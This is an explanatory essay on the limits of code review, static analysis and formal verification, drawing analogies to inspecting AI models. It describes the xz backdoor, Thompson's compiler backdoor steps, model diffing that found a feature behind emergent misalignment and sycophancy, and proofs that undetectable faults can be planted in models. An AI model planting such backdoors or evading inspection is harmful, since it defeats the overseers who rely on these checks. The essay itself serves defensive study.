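*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) compared what programmers at Microsoft wanted from review with what they got. Of the 873 programmers and testers surveyed, 44 per cent gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, more than gave any other reason. Of the 570 review comments the researchers classified, only 78 (14 per cent) concerned defects, and most of these pointed out small slips in logic. Five concerned security. Comments about making the code tidier or easier to read were twice as common as those about defects, at 29 per cent.

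Other researchers found a similar balance. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius examined 32 reviews by professionals and students, and found that 75 per cent of the problems identified had no effect on what the software visibly did. In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) studied more than 1,400 changes that programmers made to code under review, rather than review comments, which may lead to nothing. Again, about three quarters affected only how easy the code was to maintain. When choosing projects to study, they considered more than 30 that claimed some kind of regular review, but only two turned out to review every change.

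None of these figures measures how many defects the reviewers missed. If a quarter of the problems they find affect how the program works, they may be catching nearly all such problems or very few. As with the mammograms, measuring the share they miss requires cases in which somebody else already knows what there is to find.

In one experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that they differed partly in how much evidence they wanted before reporting something. Radiologists seem to face the same trade-off between missed findings and false alarms. Everyday review may well do worse than this experiment, because the application was small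 and the developers knew they were looking for security flaws.

In a later online experiment, 146 people, most of them software developers, reviewed code that failed to check its input properly. They were much more likely to notice the flaw when it was easy to see how an attacker could exploit it. Prompting them to look again also helped, but many still missed the flaw when the attack was not obvious. A checklist helped radiologists notice a breast mass on a chest scan, but a security flaw can be hard to recognise even when a reviewer is looking straight at it.

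The Microsoft programmers attributed this to the difficulty of understanding a change, and especially the reason for it, which many called the hardest part of a review. They also said that finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review. A reviewer can object to a badly named variable after a few seconds, but has to know what the surrounding code is for before noticing that a condition is wrong. In the survey, 91 per cent said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82 per cent said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, mostly deeper and more detailed. One senior developer had seen quite a few reviews in which someone commented on the formatting and missed a security problem.

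### What review does well

Programmers still review code because it has other benefits. An early Google employee told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced review mainly to make developers write code that other people could understand, and that finding bugs was a bonus. In their survey, only 2 of 44 developers said the comments on a recent change had revealed a bug, yet all 44 considered review at Google valuable.

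Review also spreads knowledge. Reviewers learn about code they didn't write, so several people can repair it if its author leaves. At Google, developers in their first year typically received more than twice as many comments per change as more experienced colleagues. Sadowski and colleagues think reviewers need to ask fewer questions as an author gets to know the code.

Code review probably prevents some defects indirectly by making code easier to follow, since programmers make fewer mistakes in code they understand. *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two* (Bavota and Russo, 2015) cites research in which the parts of a program with the highest share of reviewed changes needed less fixing after release. This correlation may not be causal, because teams that review carefully may also test carefully.

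### When AI writes the code

All of these benefits depend on people having time to read the code. AI systems can now write code much faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests (proposed changes submitted for review) that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, so the company kept up by letting more changes skip human review.

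The share of changes that developers later had to undo fell by about a fifth, as the number undone grew 1.4-fold while the total grew 1.8-fold. This share is an imperfect measure of quality, because developers undo only the mistakes they notice, and they may notice fewer when fewer people read the code. When people reviewed AI-written changes, they left about 9 per cent more comments than on other changes, and the AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to approval. AI may have received the harder tasks, which would explain some of the delay.

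The same trend appears in public code for AI research and development. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter on the code-sharing site GitHub. By the end of the period, at least 17 per cent showed traces of AI authorship, and the true share is probably higher because AI use often leaves no trace. In the median quarter, the share of changes formally reviewed by another person was 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for others. Human comments per thousand lines had also fallen by roughly half since early 2024. Some of that fall may be harmless, for instance if AI systems write longer but simpler code, or if an automated reviewer catches the trivial problems first.

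*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp of programmers that regards human review as the bottleneck and another that wants people to remain accountable at every step. StrongDM, a software company in the first camp, instructs its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". The paper warns that the growing review load can tire reviewers and lead to shallow or skipped reviews.

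An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but the number of reviews it completes doesn't show how many defects it finds. It may also miss the same defects the author missed if the same model, or a similar one, wrote the code. As with medical tests, a second check helps most when its errors are unrelated to those of the first, and the errors of two copies of one model are probably related.

### The xz backdoor

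The defects discussed so far were honest mistakes. An author who wants to hide something can study what reviewers look at and put the harmful code elsewhere.

The best-known recent case involved xz, a free program for compressing files that comes with most versions of the Linux operating system. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the project for about two years and gained enough trust to help run it. In early 2024 this person released versions of xz containing a hidden backdoor that could have let the attacker run commands on many of the computers that used them.

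Ordinary review had little chance of stopping this attack, because the attacker had become one of the people who approved changes. The attacker had also disguised the harmful code as test data, which programmers rarely read. The instructions that activated it were in the packaged release but not in the public repository, where others would review changes. Anyone who compared the two line by line could have found the extra instructions, but nobody had a particular reason to.

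Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor after noticing during performance tests that remote logins were using more processing power than they should and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the problem to xz and published a warning in March 2024, before the affected versions had reached most Linux users.

Freund could hardly have identified the backdoor without looking inside the program, but he knew where to look because of the login delay. This was partly luck, since a more efficient backdoor might not have slowed logins noticeably. For AI models, the case supports combining inspection with close attention to small anomalies in behaviour. It gives less support to the hope that someone inspecting a model without such a lead would find the fault.

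### Thompson's compiler

The full set of released xz files contained the evidence. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a worse possibility in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. He showed how a program could contain a backdoor without any trace of it in the source code.

Thompson's trick corrupts the compiler, so that the program the computer runs no longer matches the source code that programmers read:

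1. The attacker adds a rule to the compiler's source code. Whenever the compiler processes the program that checks passwords, it inserts a backdoor that accepts a secret password.
2. The attacker adds another rule. Whenever the compiler processes its own source code, it inserts both rules into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this source code, installs the resulting compiler, and deletes both rules from the source.

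The source code of the password program and the compiler is now clean, so a reviewer could read every line without finding anything wrong. But the installed compiler still contains the rules, and any new compiler it builds from the clean source will contain them too. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code. He added that an attacker could use the same trick at a lower level, even in the hardware, where it would be harder to detect.

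As a partial defence, the computer scientist David Wheeler later proposed building the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler, and using the result to build the same source again. If the suspect compiler is clean, the final version should match it exactly under suitable conditions, and any difference needs explaining. The test works as long as the second compiler doesn't contain the same trick.

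Thompson's argument supports interpretability in one way. Developers who read a model's training code and find nothing wrong have learned little about what the model will do, whereas interpretability researchers examine the weights and activations that the computer uses. But these researchers rely on features to make sense of the weights and activations, and a feature's label can look harmless while the computation behind it does something else.

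### Comparing two versions of a model

Reviewers rely on diffs because it is easier to check what changed than to read an entire program. Goodfire proposes the same shortcut for neural networks through model diffing, in which researchers compare the internals of two versions of a model to find out what training changed. It calls this "analogous to a git diff", after Git, the software most programmers use to track versions. Goodfire expects the method to help even when developers don't know what they are looking for.

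A Git diff of the correction to the averaging function would be very short:

```
- count = 2
+ count = 3
```

The minus sign marks the line the programmer removed, and the plus sign marks its replacement. Researchers can compare two networks just as exactly by subtracting one set of weights from the other. But further training usually changes a large share of the weights by tiny amounts, so the result may be billions of small numbers that nobody can interpret.

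Researchers therefore usually compare features. They run both models on the same prompts, break the activations of each down into a shared set of features, and rank the features by how much their activity has changed. For an update like the one that made ChatGPT flatter its users, the top of the list might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Feature | Active before the update | Active after the update |
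|---|---|---|
| Praise for the user | 4% of answers | 19% of answers |
| Agreement with the user | 11% of answers | 17% of answers |
| Exclamation marks | 9% of answers | 12% of answers |
| Names of capital cities | 3% of answers | 3% of answers |

A developer who saw the first row would have good reason to investigate, but a real list could be much longer. If one in 10,000 of the 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet changed noticeably, the developer would have 3,000 rows to read, compared with 24 lines in a typical change at Google. Comparing the two versions this way can also miss something important if the shared set has no feature for what the new version has learned.

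Goodfire's essay gives no figures for how well the method works, but researchers at OpenAI reported an encouraging result in 2025. They had trained a model on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They compared the model's features before and after this training and found that one associated with morally dubious characters had become more active. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the retrained model reduced them. This goes further than a ranked list because the experiments tested the cause. However, the researchers already knew that the model misbehaved and what data had caused it, so their task was much easier than that of developers who don't know whether anything is wrong.

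A code reviewer can also ask the author what a change is for. The programmers at Microsoft often did this, in comments or in person, because they found the reason for a change the hardest thing to work out from the code. Nobody can answer that question about a change in a network's weights. The training program altered each weight because doing so reduced the loss on some examples, which explains how the change came about but doesn't give it a purpose. The developers can say what they wanted from the training as a whole and review the data they chose for it. But OpenAI did not intend ChatGPT to flatter people extravagantly, so knowing the company's intentions would not have explained the flattery.

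## Why static analysis cannot clear a program of defects

Static analysis cannot certify that a program has no defects, although it might seem the form of inspection most likely to do so. A static analyser is a program that examines another program's code without running it. It can check millions of lines overnight against the same set of rules, whereas Fagan's inspection teams found fewer errors after about two hours, and someone reviewing a diff may never see the line that matters.

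### Following a value that may be empty

Programs often crash because they try to use a value that isn't there. Suppose a shop's program sends a message to a customer:

```
1  customer = empty
2  if name is in the database:
3      customer = database record for name
4  send a message to customer.email
```

If the name isn't in the database, the program skips line 3 and crashes at line 4, because an empty variable has no email address. Someone who tested the program only with existing customers would never see the crash.

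The analyser works out what the variable could contain at each point on every path through the code, without picking a name to test.

| Point in the program | What "customer" could contain |
|---|---|
| After line 1 | Nothing |
| After line 3, if the name is in the database | A record |
| After line 2, if the name is not in the database | Nothing |
| Just before line 4 | A record or nothing |

Two routes meet just before line 4, so the analyser combines the possibilities from both. It warns the programmer about line 4 because the variable could be empty there. When the code contains a loop, the analyser repeats the calculation until it finds no new possibilities, which doesn't take long when there are only two.

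The same method works across functions. The analyser summarises each function, for instance as "may return an empty value", and uses the summary wherever other code calls that function. Facebook's analyser, Infer, found a defect of this kind in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, by following a chain of 61 steps through several functions, which a person reading a diff would be unlikely to do.

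A small change to the example produces a false alarm:

```
1  customer = empty
2  if name is in the database:
3      customer = database record for name
4  if name is in the database:
5      send a message to customer.email
```

This version is safe as long as nobody adds the name to the database between lines 2 and 4, because line 5 then runs only if line 3 has run. But a simple analyser combines the two routes before line 4. It then records that the variable might be empty, but not that this happens only when the name is missing, so it warns about line 5. A more precise analyser could keep the routes apart, but each new test in the code can double their number. Twenty tests in a row can give about a million routes, and a large program contains many thousands of tests.

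### Why no analyser can be right about every program

A faster computer could follow more routes, but no computer could get rid of all the mistakes. The proof starts from the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be unsolvable in 1936. Suppose somebody had written a function, halts(P, x), that always reported correctly whether program P would eventually finish when given the input x. A programmer could then write this:

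```
contrary(P):
    if halts(P, P):
        loop forever
    otherwise:
        finish
```

Suppose a function called "halts" could always determine whether a program finishes on a given input. We could then write a program called "contrary" that takes the code of any program P, uses "halts" to check whether P would finish when given its own code, and does the opposite. When "contrary" runs on its own code, it loops forever if "halts" returns "yes" and finishes if "halts" returns "no". Either answer is wrong, so nobody can write a "halts" function that is always right.

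Now suppose somebody had a perfect analyser for empty variables. A programmer who wanted to know whether P finishes on x could give the analyser this program:

```
run P on input x inside a simulator
customer = empty
send a message to customer.email
```

The simulator keeps any crash in P from affecting the rest of the program. The last line crashes, but it runs only if P finishes. A perfect analyser would therefore warn about the program if P finishes and clear it if P doesn't, which would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, there is no perfect analyser.

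In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a general version of this result. Rice's theorem covers every property of what programs do, except properties that all programs have or none has. Examples are "never sends out a password" and "always returns the average of its inputs". The proof is nearly the same. It takes a program G that has the property and puts it after the simulation of P. The combined program has the property if P finishes, because it then does what G does, and lacks the property if P never finishes, because it then does nothing. (If a program that does nothing has the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead.) Anyone who could always tell whether a program has the property could therefore solve the halting problem.

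An analyser that always gives an answer must be wrong about some programs, and its designers can only choose which kinds of mistake it makes. One that warns whenever it can't rule out a crash will miss no crashes but will raise false alarms, while one that warns only about defects it can prove will miss others. Most tools are designed to allow some mistakes of both kinds.

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for all programs. Researchers can still prove that a particular program is correct, and they have done so for some carefully written ones. The theorem doesn't establish how often an analyser will be wrong, so researchers have to test real analysers to find out how good they are.

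### How many known bugs the tools catch

*How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (Habib and Pradel, 2018) tested three widely used analysers on 15 Java projects with 594 known bugs. The researchers used a program to match the tools' warnings to the bugs, then checked each apparent match by hand. Together, the tools missed 95.5 per cent of the bugs, according to Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), so they caught about 27. The tools mostly caught different bugs, so a programmer would catch more by running more than one.

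The sample probably makes the tools look worse than they are, because it leaves out bugs that programmers had removed earlier, perhaps with the help of an analyser. It contains only bugs that survived until somebody noticed them, but those are the bugs a final check would need to find.

Habib and Pradel found that variants of the existing checks could have caught some of the missed bugs. Others were specific to the program's purpose and matched no general pattern. The averaging function that divides by 2 instead of 3 is a bug of this kind. It uses no empty variable and breaks no rule of the language, so an analyser would not flag it without a specification of what the function should compute.

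Better rules might help static analysers find many more defects. Never Work in Theory's *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (2023) summarises a study in which Mehrpour and LaToza turned problems that people had found in code review into rules. They concluded that analysers might be able to detect as many as three quarters of all bugs. This is an estimate of what is possible in principle, since somebody has to notice a kind of problem before writing a rule for it.

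Wimmer and Schwalb's paper on two industrial case studies shows why companies buy static analysers but can't rely on them. An analyser would pay for itself if it caught only three or four defects that would otherwise have reached customers. But among the defects that did reach customers, Wimmer and Schwalb found none that the tools could have detected.

The choice of test bugs can also make a tool look better than it is. Many evaluations use bugs that researchers inserted. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code* (2022) notes that such bugs are relatively easy to spot, because they are usually small changes to a single instruction. Results from planted-flaw models call for similar caution, because a tool that finds faults researchers trained into a model in a few days may do worse on a fault that arose gradually during ordinary training.

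### Why programmers ignore true warnings

An analyser's warning improves a program only if somebody acts on it. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey and colleagues, 2010) describes what the makers of Coverity, a commercial analyser, learned from about 700 customers. They found that when more than about 30 per cent of the warnings are false, people begin to ignore the tool and dismiss its more complicated true warnings as false, which lowers their trust further. Coverity's makers aimed to keep false warnings below 20 per cent, and they usually chose to raise fewer false alarms rather than find more bugs.

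These figures are shares of all warnings, so they are comparable with the earlier screening example, in which about 85 per cent of positive results were false. Programmers would probably switch off a tool with that share of false warnings.

Customers also rejected true warnings that they didn't understand. One programmer wrongly insisted that C allows a program to write one place past the end of an array. For many years Coverity left out checks for errors caused by parallel tasks interfering with each other, because its makers could find these errors without much trouble but couldn't explain them to many of their users.

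Coverity customers with fewer than about 1,000 bugs tended to fix them all. Those with more bugs often listed the old ones, left them alone and fixed only new ones. This is sensible, because changing code that nobody has touched for years may break something. But it could make a better tool unwelcome. One company had fixed about 1,200 of 2,400 reported errors when it installed a new version, which reported 3,600. The manager was furious because his team's progress seemed to have vanished and the old version had missed so much.

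Facebook had a similar experience with Infer. At first the analyser ran once a night on all the company's Android code. The Infer team checked the warnings, kept false ones to what they thought was under 20 per cent, and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the developers best placed to solve them. The developers fixed almost none. Facebook then had Infer comment on each new change during code review, with the same analysis and the same rate of false alarms, and developers fixed more than 70 per cent of the problems it reported.

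The developers gave two reasons. A warning about old code interrupted their current work, whereas during review they already had the code in mind. And a problem in a new change was likely to be relevant to the person who had just written it, while the author of old code might have left the company. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the nightly list covered old code and the review comments covered only new problems. Developers may reasonably have thought bugs in old code less urgent because it had already been running for some time. Still, the improvement was very large, and by 2019 Facebook's developers had fixed over 100,000 problems that Infer had flagged. An interpretability team might similarly get more response if it reports a suspicious feature while its colleagues are still working on the training run that produced it.

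### AI searches of long-reviewed software

In 2026 AI systems began to find large numbers of security flaws in software that people and analysers had already examined for years. The best-documented search used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic shared with about 50 partners from April 2026 through Project Glasswing. Anthropic also used the model to search open-source software, and by 22 May it had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 projects, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

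The maintainer of radare2, a tool for taking programs apart, explains in *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) that Anthropic's system builds the program with extra checks for memory errors, runs it and tries to produce an input that triggers the suspected flaw. This is an experiment of the kind Zeller recommends. A crash shows that the defect is real, so the method removes many false alarms that an ordinary analyser would raise. Failing to trigger a crash doesn't show that the program is sound, because it may still contain a defect that the system didn't test for.

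The maintainer of radare2, pancake, had checked its more than a million lines of code for years with static analysis and with tools that feed a program random input. Earlier in 2026 he had also fixed everything that an OpenAI system found. He then received 372 reports from Anthropic's system and found no false alarms among them. Each search had missed defects that the next one found, and nobody knows how many remain.

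The maintainers of curl, which transfers data for a vast number of applications, got a less impressive result from Mythos Preview. It reported five vulnerabilities. According to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability.

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the whole search on a dashboard. Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, copied the wording of the dashboard's May version.

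| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible vulnerabilities and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 per cent. That would be an excellent rate for an analyser, but it may not hold for the other 31,590, because the firms prioritise findings that look serious. A finding also counts as confirmed even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers don't intend to fix it. Nobody outside the projects had reviewed 3,225 of the 5,087 reports before they went out, so some of those may also be false.

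Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures without giving details, and found it strange that maintainers had patched almost nothing. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so anyone can later check that the details haven't been altered. But outsiders can't use the hash to check whether an unpublished finding is real.

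Garrity, who works for a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, compared the dashboard with this list of fingerprints after an update in August. The list showed 245 findings as withdrawn, which made him doubt the high rate of confirmed findings. The withdrawals are weak evidence for that doubt, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when someone edits its details and a new entry replaces it, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). It is harder to explain why the dashboard reported 421 patches when the list showed only 202 findings as fixed.

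His comparison of severity ratings may be more important. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5 per cent critical or high, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Many of the findings may resemble the small thyroid tumours in South Korea. The flaws are real, but any in code that an attacker can't reach would never have harmed anyone.

### Finding bugs faster than people can fix them

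Between May and November, the share of reported vulnerabilities that maintainers had patched doubled, but the number still waiting tripled. Some of the backlog is recent. Maintainers normally have 90 days before the details become public, and those who received a report in late October had hardly begun. Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers release unannounced. Even so, it acknowledges that fixing has become the bottleneck, and some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly.

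Security reports create work before anyone writes a fix. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, OpenSSL received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives up to 70. Over 12 months, slightly more than 400 reports led to 43 published vulnerabilities. Someone had to read and answer the others too, and showing that a flaw can't be exploited is often harder than confirming that it can. The maintainers of curl stopped accepting security reports for all of July 2026 because they needed a rest, as Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software* reports.

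How fast bugs get fixed depends largely on who maintains the code and how many maintainers there are. Before releasing Firefox 150, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found in the browser. More than 100 developers worked on this for about two months, according to pancake, the maintainer of radare2. He works on radare2 mostly alone, as a hobby, and received 372 reports in one email. His project's rules call for a fix within 24 hours.

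Better reports also seem to help. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft used an AI system to search six open-source projects. It produced 9,791 findings. Software and security researchers removed the duplicates and checked the rest. The maintainers received 99 reports, each with a suggested fix, and had fixed 55 of the defects by 15 November. 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) adds that 14 of those fixes had reached a released version, and that the researchers spent an average of two days checking each project by hand.

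Microsoft had a similar rate with Linux, where maintainers had accepted 38 fixes after 59 reports (Zhang, 2026, *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*). Both rates are far above Anthropic's 12.4 per cent, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the batches were small and the six projects in the GitHub trial belonged to a programme that funds security work. A trial that randomly assigned projects to receive checked or unchecked reports would better show how much the checking helps.

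AI systems can write fixes as well as find bugs. Google's CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (2026). But a fix can break other software that relies on the old behaviour, or introduce a new defect, so a maintainer still has to understand it. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Bressers (2026) interviews Hoodlet, who co-wrote a study of how often AI-written patches succeed. The main result, given in the title, is that half of them don't work.

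Even a good patch protects only the people who install it. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) cites research in which companies took 358 days to deal with half of the known vulnerabilities in the third-party components they used.

AI companies have an advantage over volunteer maintainers because they own their models and can pay to correct them. But they could still find problems faster than they can fix them, as the maintainers do. If a tool flagged 10,000 features in a new model, researchers would have to work out which ones were dangerous and correct those without damaging the rest, and a tool that flagged more would add to this work without speeding it up.

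### What carries over to neural networks

Rice's theorem concerns programs that can run for any length of time on inputs of any length, so it doesn't apply directly to a network with fixed weights if its developers limit how much text it reads and writes. Such a network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token and has a finite number of possible inputs. Someone with unlimited time could try them all and settle any precisely defined question about what the network does.

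In practice this makes little difference. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens each, and nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them. (Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't apply to ordinary programs running on them either.)

A better method would reason about many inputs at once, as a static analyser does, but in 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that this is also hard. They studied networks whose neurons use the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. They showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given range can produce an output in another given range. A computer can quickly check a proposed input, but nobody knows a method that always answers the question in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists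 believe none exists.

The question is hard because each neuron can either output 0 or pass its number on. If we knew which neurons did which, the network would reduce to linear equations, and a computer could answer the question quickly. But a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Suppose a puzzle asks whether we can make each of m conditions true, where a typical condition is "a or b or c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a neuron can calculate whether the condition holds:

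1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

The result for each condition is 1 if at least one of its three parts is true and 0 if all are false. A network that adds up the results for all m conditions can output m only if the puzzle has a solution. Katz and colleagues used some extra neurons to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A fast method for checking every network would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly, and computer scientists already knew that these puzzles are NP-complete.

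This result, like Rice's, is about the worst case. Katz and colleagues still proved several properties of networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, each with 300 such neurons. Language models are far larger, and many of their important properties, such as honesty, are much harder to define than a range of outputs.

Tools for larger networks save time by approximating, so their designers face the same choice as designers of static analysers. Suppose two neurons each pass on the input x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. But a tool that records only the range of each neuron will calculate a range of −1 to 1 for the result, and may raise a false alarm. It doesn't track that the two neurons always have the same value, just as the simple analyser didn't track the connection between the customer's record and the name in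 the database.

Deliberate sabotage may be even harder to find. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant faults that no efficient method will detect, even with full access to the weights.

A model that works with tools is closer to an ordinary program. It can write code, run it, save notes in files and decide what to do next, with no fixed limit on the number of steps. Suppose a user asks such an agent to run a program P and to email a password to a stranger when P finishes. An obedient agent will send the password if and only if P finishes, so no method can correctly predict for every P whether the agent will send it. Its developers can still protect the password by checking each email before it leaves, because they then have to judge only that email rather than predict everything the agent might do.

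## How safer construction removed whole classes of defects

Reviewers and static analysers look for defects in existing code, but programmers can also write software in a way that makes certain defects impossible. The best-documented case concerns memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not access. Attackers can often use such an error to steal data or take control of the program.

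### How Rust rejects a memory error

Programmers write most operating systems largely in C and C++. These languages let a program keep a pointer, which is the address of a value in memory. Suppose a program does this:

```
1  names = a list containing "Ana" and "Ben"
2  first = pointer to the first name in the list
3  add "Cleo" to the list
4  print the name at first
```

The list occupies one continuous block of memory. If the block has no room for a third name at line 3, the program copies the list to a larger block and frees the old one. The pointer still holds the old address, so line 4 prints whatever is there now, which could be part of a password. If there is room, line 4 prints "Ana". A C++ compiler accepts this code, and the program may pass many tests before the list moves.

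Rust, which has been in stable release since 2015, prevents this by forbidding a program from changing a value that it will later read through an existing pointer. Line 3 changes the list and line 4 then uses the pointer, so the compiler reports an error and doesn't produce a program. The programmer can fix it by adding "Cleo" before creating the pointer, or by copying the name instead of pointing to it.

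The compiler rejects the code even if the list has enough spare room that nothing would go wrong. No analyser can be right about every program, and Rust's designers chose to have the compiler reject some safe programs rather than accept unsafe ones. Programmers can ignore an analyser's false alarms, but they can't run a Rust program until they have removed the error, so they learn to write code the compiler can check.

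Rust leaves some checks until the program runs. If a program tries to read the tenth item in a list of three, it stops instead of reading whatever lies beyond the list. The compiler cannot check some other operations at all, such as controlling hardware. Programmers put these in blocks marked "unsafe", which show reviewers where to look.

A mistake in an unsafe block can undermine the safe code that relies on it. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft researchers found memory errors in Rust's own core libraries, including some that safe code could trigger. Rust's rules also cover only some kinds of mistake. The averaging function that divides by 2 instead of 3 would still compile.

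### Memory errors in Android

Around 2019 Google began writing more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages, such as Java, Kotlin and Rust, while leaving most of the existing C and C++ in place. The results appear in a series of publications (Google, 2022; Google, 2024; Vander Stoep, *Rust in Android*, 2025).

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
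| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected in September) | 24% |
| 2025 | – | Below 20% |

Judging by the figures, vulnerabilities other than memory errors roughly doubled at first, from about 70 in 2019 to about 150 in 2022, so the monthly total for all vulnerabilities stayed near 20. Most of these others were less serious than memory errors, which in 2022 made up 36 per cent of all vulnerabilities but 86 per cent of those with the highest severity rating.

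It may seem odd that changing only the new code had such a large effect. Google explains that vulnerabilities are most common in new code and become rarer as it ages, roughly according to this formula:

density after t years = initial density × e^(−t/λ)

Here λ is the average time a vulnerability survives. If that is 2.5 years, as Google assumed in a simulation, five-year-old code has e⁻², or about 14 per cent, of its original density of vulnerabilities. Once programmers stop adding new memory errors, the number remaining should fall quickly.

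The vulnerabilities in the formula disappear because people find and fix them, so Google's strategy still depends on inspecting old code. The survival times also cover only vulnerabilities that somebody eventually found. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) describes an update in November 2026 that fixed 216 flaws. The worst was a memory error in C++ code for making preview images. The file has a copyright notice from 2017, but nobody has established when the error entered it. The fix is unavailable to the 43.6 per cent of active Android devices that run older versions.

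Over the same period, Google also introduced a hardened memory allocator (the software that assigns memory to programs) and tools that detect memory errors on phones in everyday use, and it expanded its testing with random input. Some of these changes prevent memory errors or make them harder to exploit, while others find more errors and so raise the count. Google acknowledges that correlation doesn't establish causation, but argues that the tools can't account for the whole decline because other projects adopted them without a similar change.

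Comparing languages within Android gives stronger evidence. By late 2025 Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical rate for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines. A rate based on one vulnerability is very uncertain, but even if the true rate for Rust were five times higher, the rate for C and C++ would still be about a thousand times that.

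The comparison is somewhat unfair to C and C++, since people have had many more years to find errors in the older code. Teams may also have chosen Rust for different kinds of work. But neither seems enough to explain a thousandfold difference, especially since new code normally has the most vulnerabilities.

The one potential vulnerability was in unsafe Rust code for reading images. Google caught it before any public release, and the hardened allocator would have prevented attackers from exploiting it. The allocator also helped people notice the error by making the program crash instead of silently overwriting memory.

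Vander Stoep reports that safer code also took less time to write. Rust changes needed about 20 per cent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25 per cent less time in review. Google undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Many of the programmers work in both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, but C++ changes may more often involve old and complicated parts of the system.

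### What a machine-checked proof covers

Programmers who want to rule out more than memory errors can write a specification and prove that the program meets it. A well-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which parts of the computer each program can use. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C do only what its specification allows.

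The specification describes mathematically how each operation may change the state of the system. The researchers then proved that the C code can make only the changes the specification permits. They used a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof, so readers don't have to trust the researchers' reasoning. The proof rules out crashes and memory errors in the C code for every possible input, which testing could not do.

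The work took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools. The researchers assumed that the compiler, the processor, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of low-level code were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors by proving that the compiled program matched the C code.

In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, weaknesses in processors that let one program infer another's secrets from how long certain operations take. seL4's proof did not cover timing, so it could not rule out leaks of this kind.

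CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, has a proof that the instructions it produces behave as the source program requires. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested it and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the answers the compiled versions gave. If the answers differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake, so they could find errors without knowing the right answer in advance.

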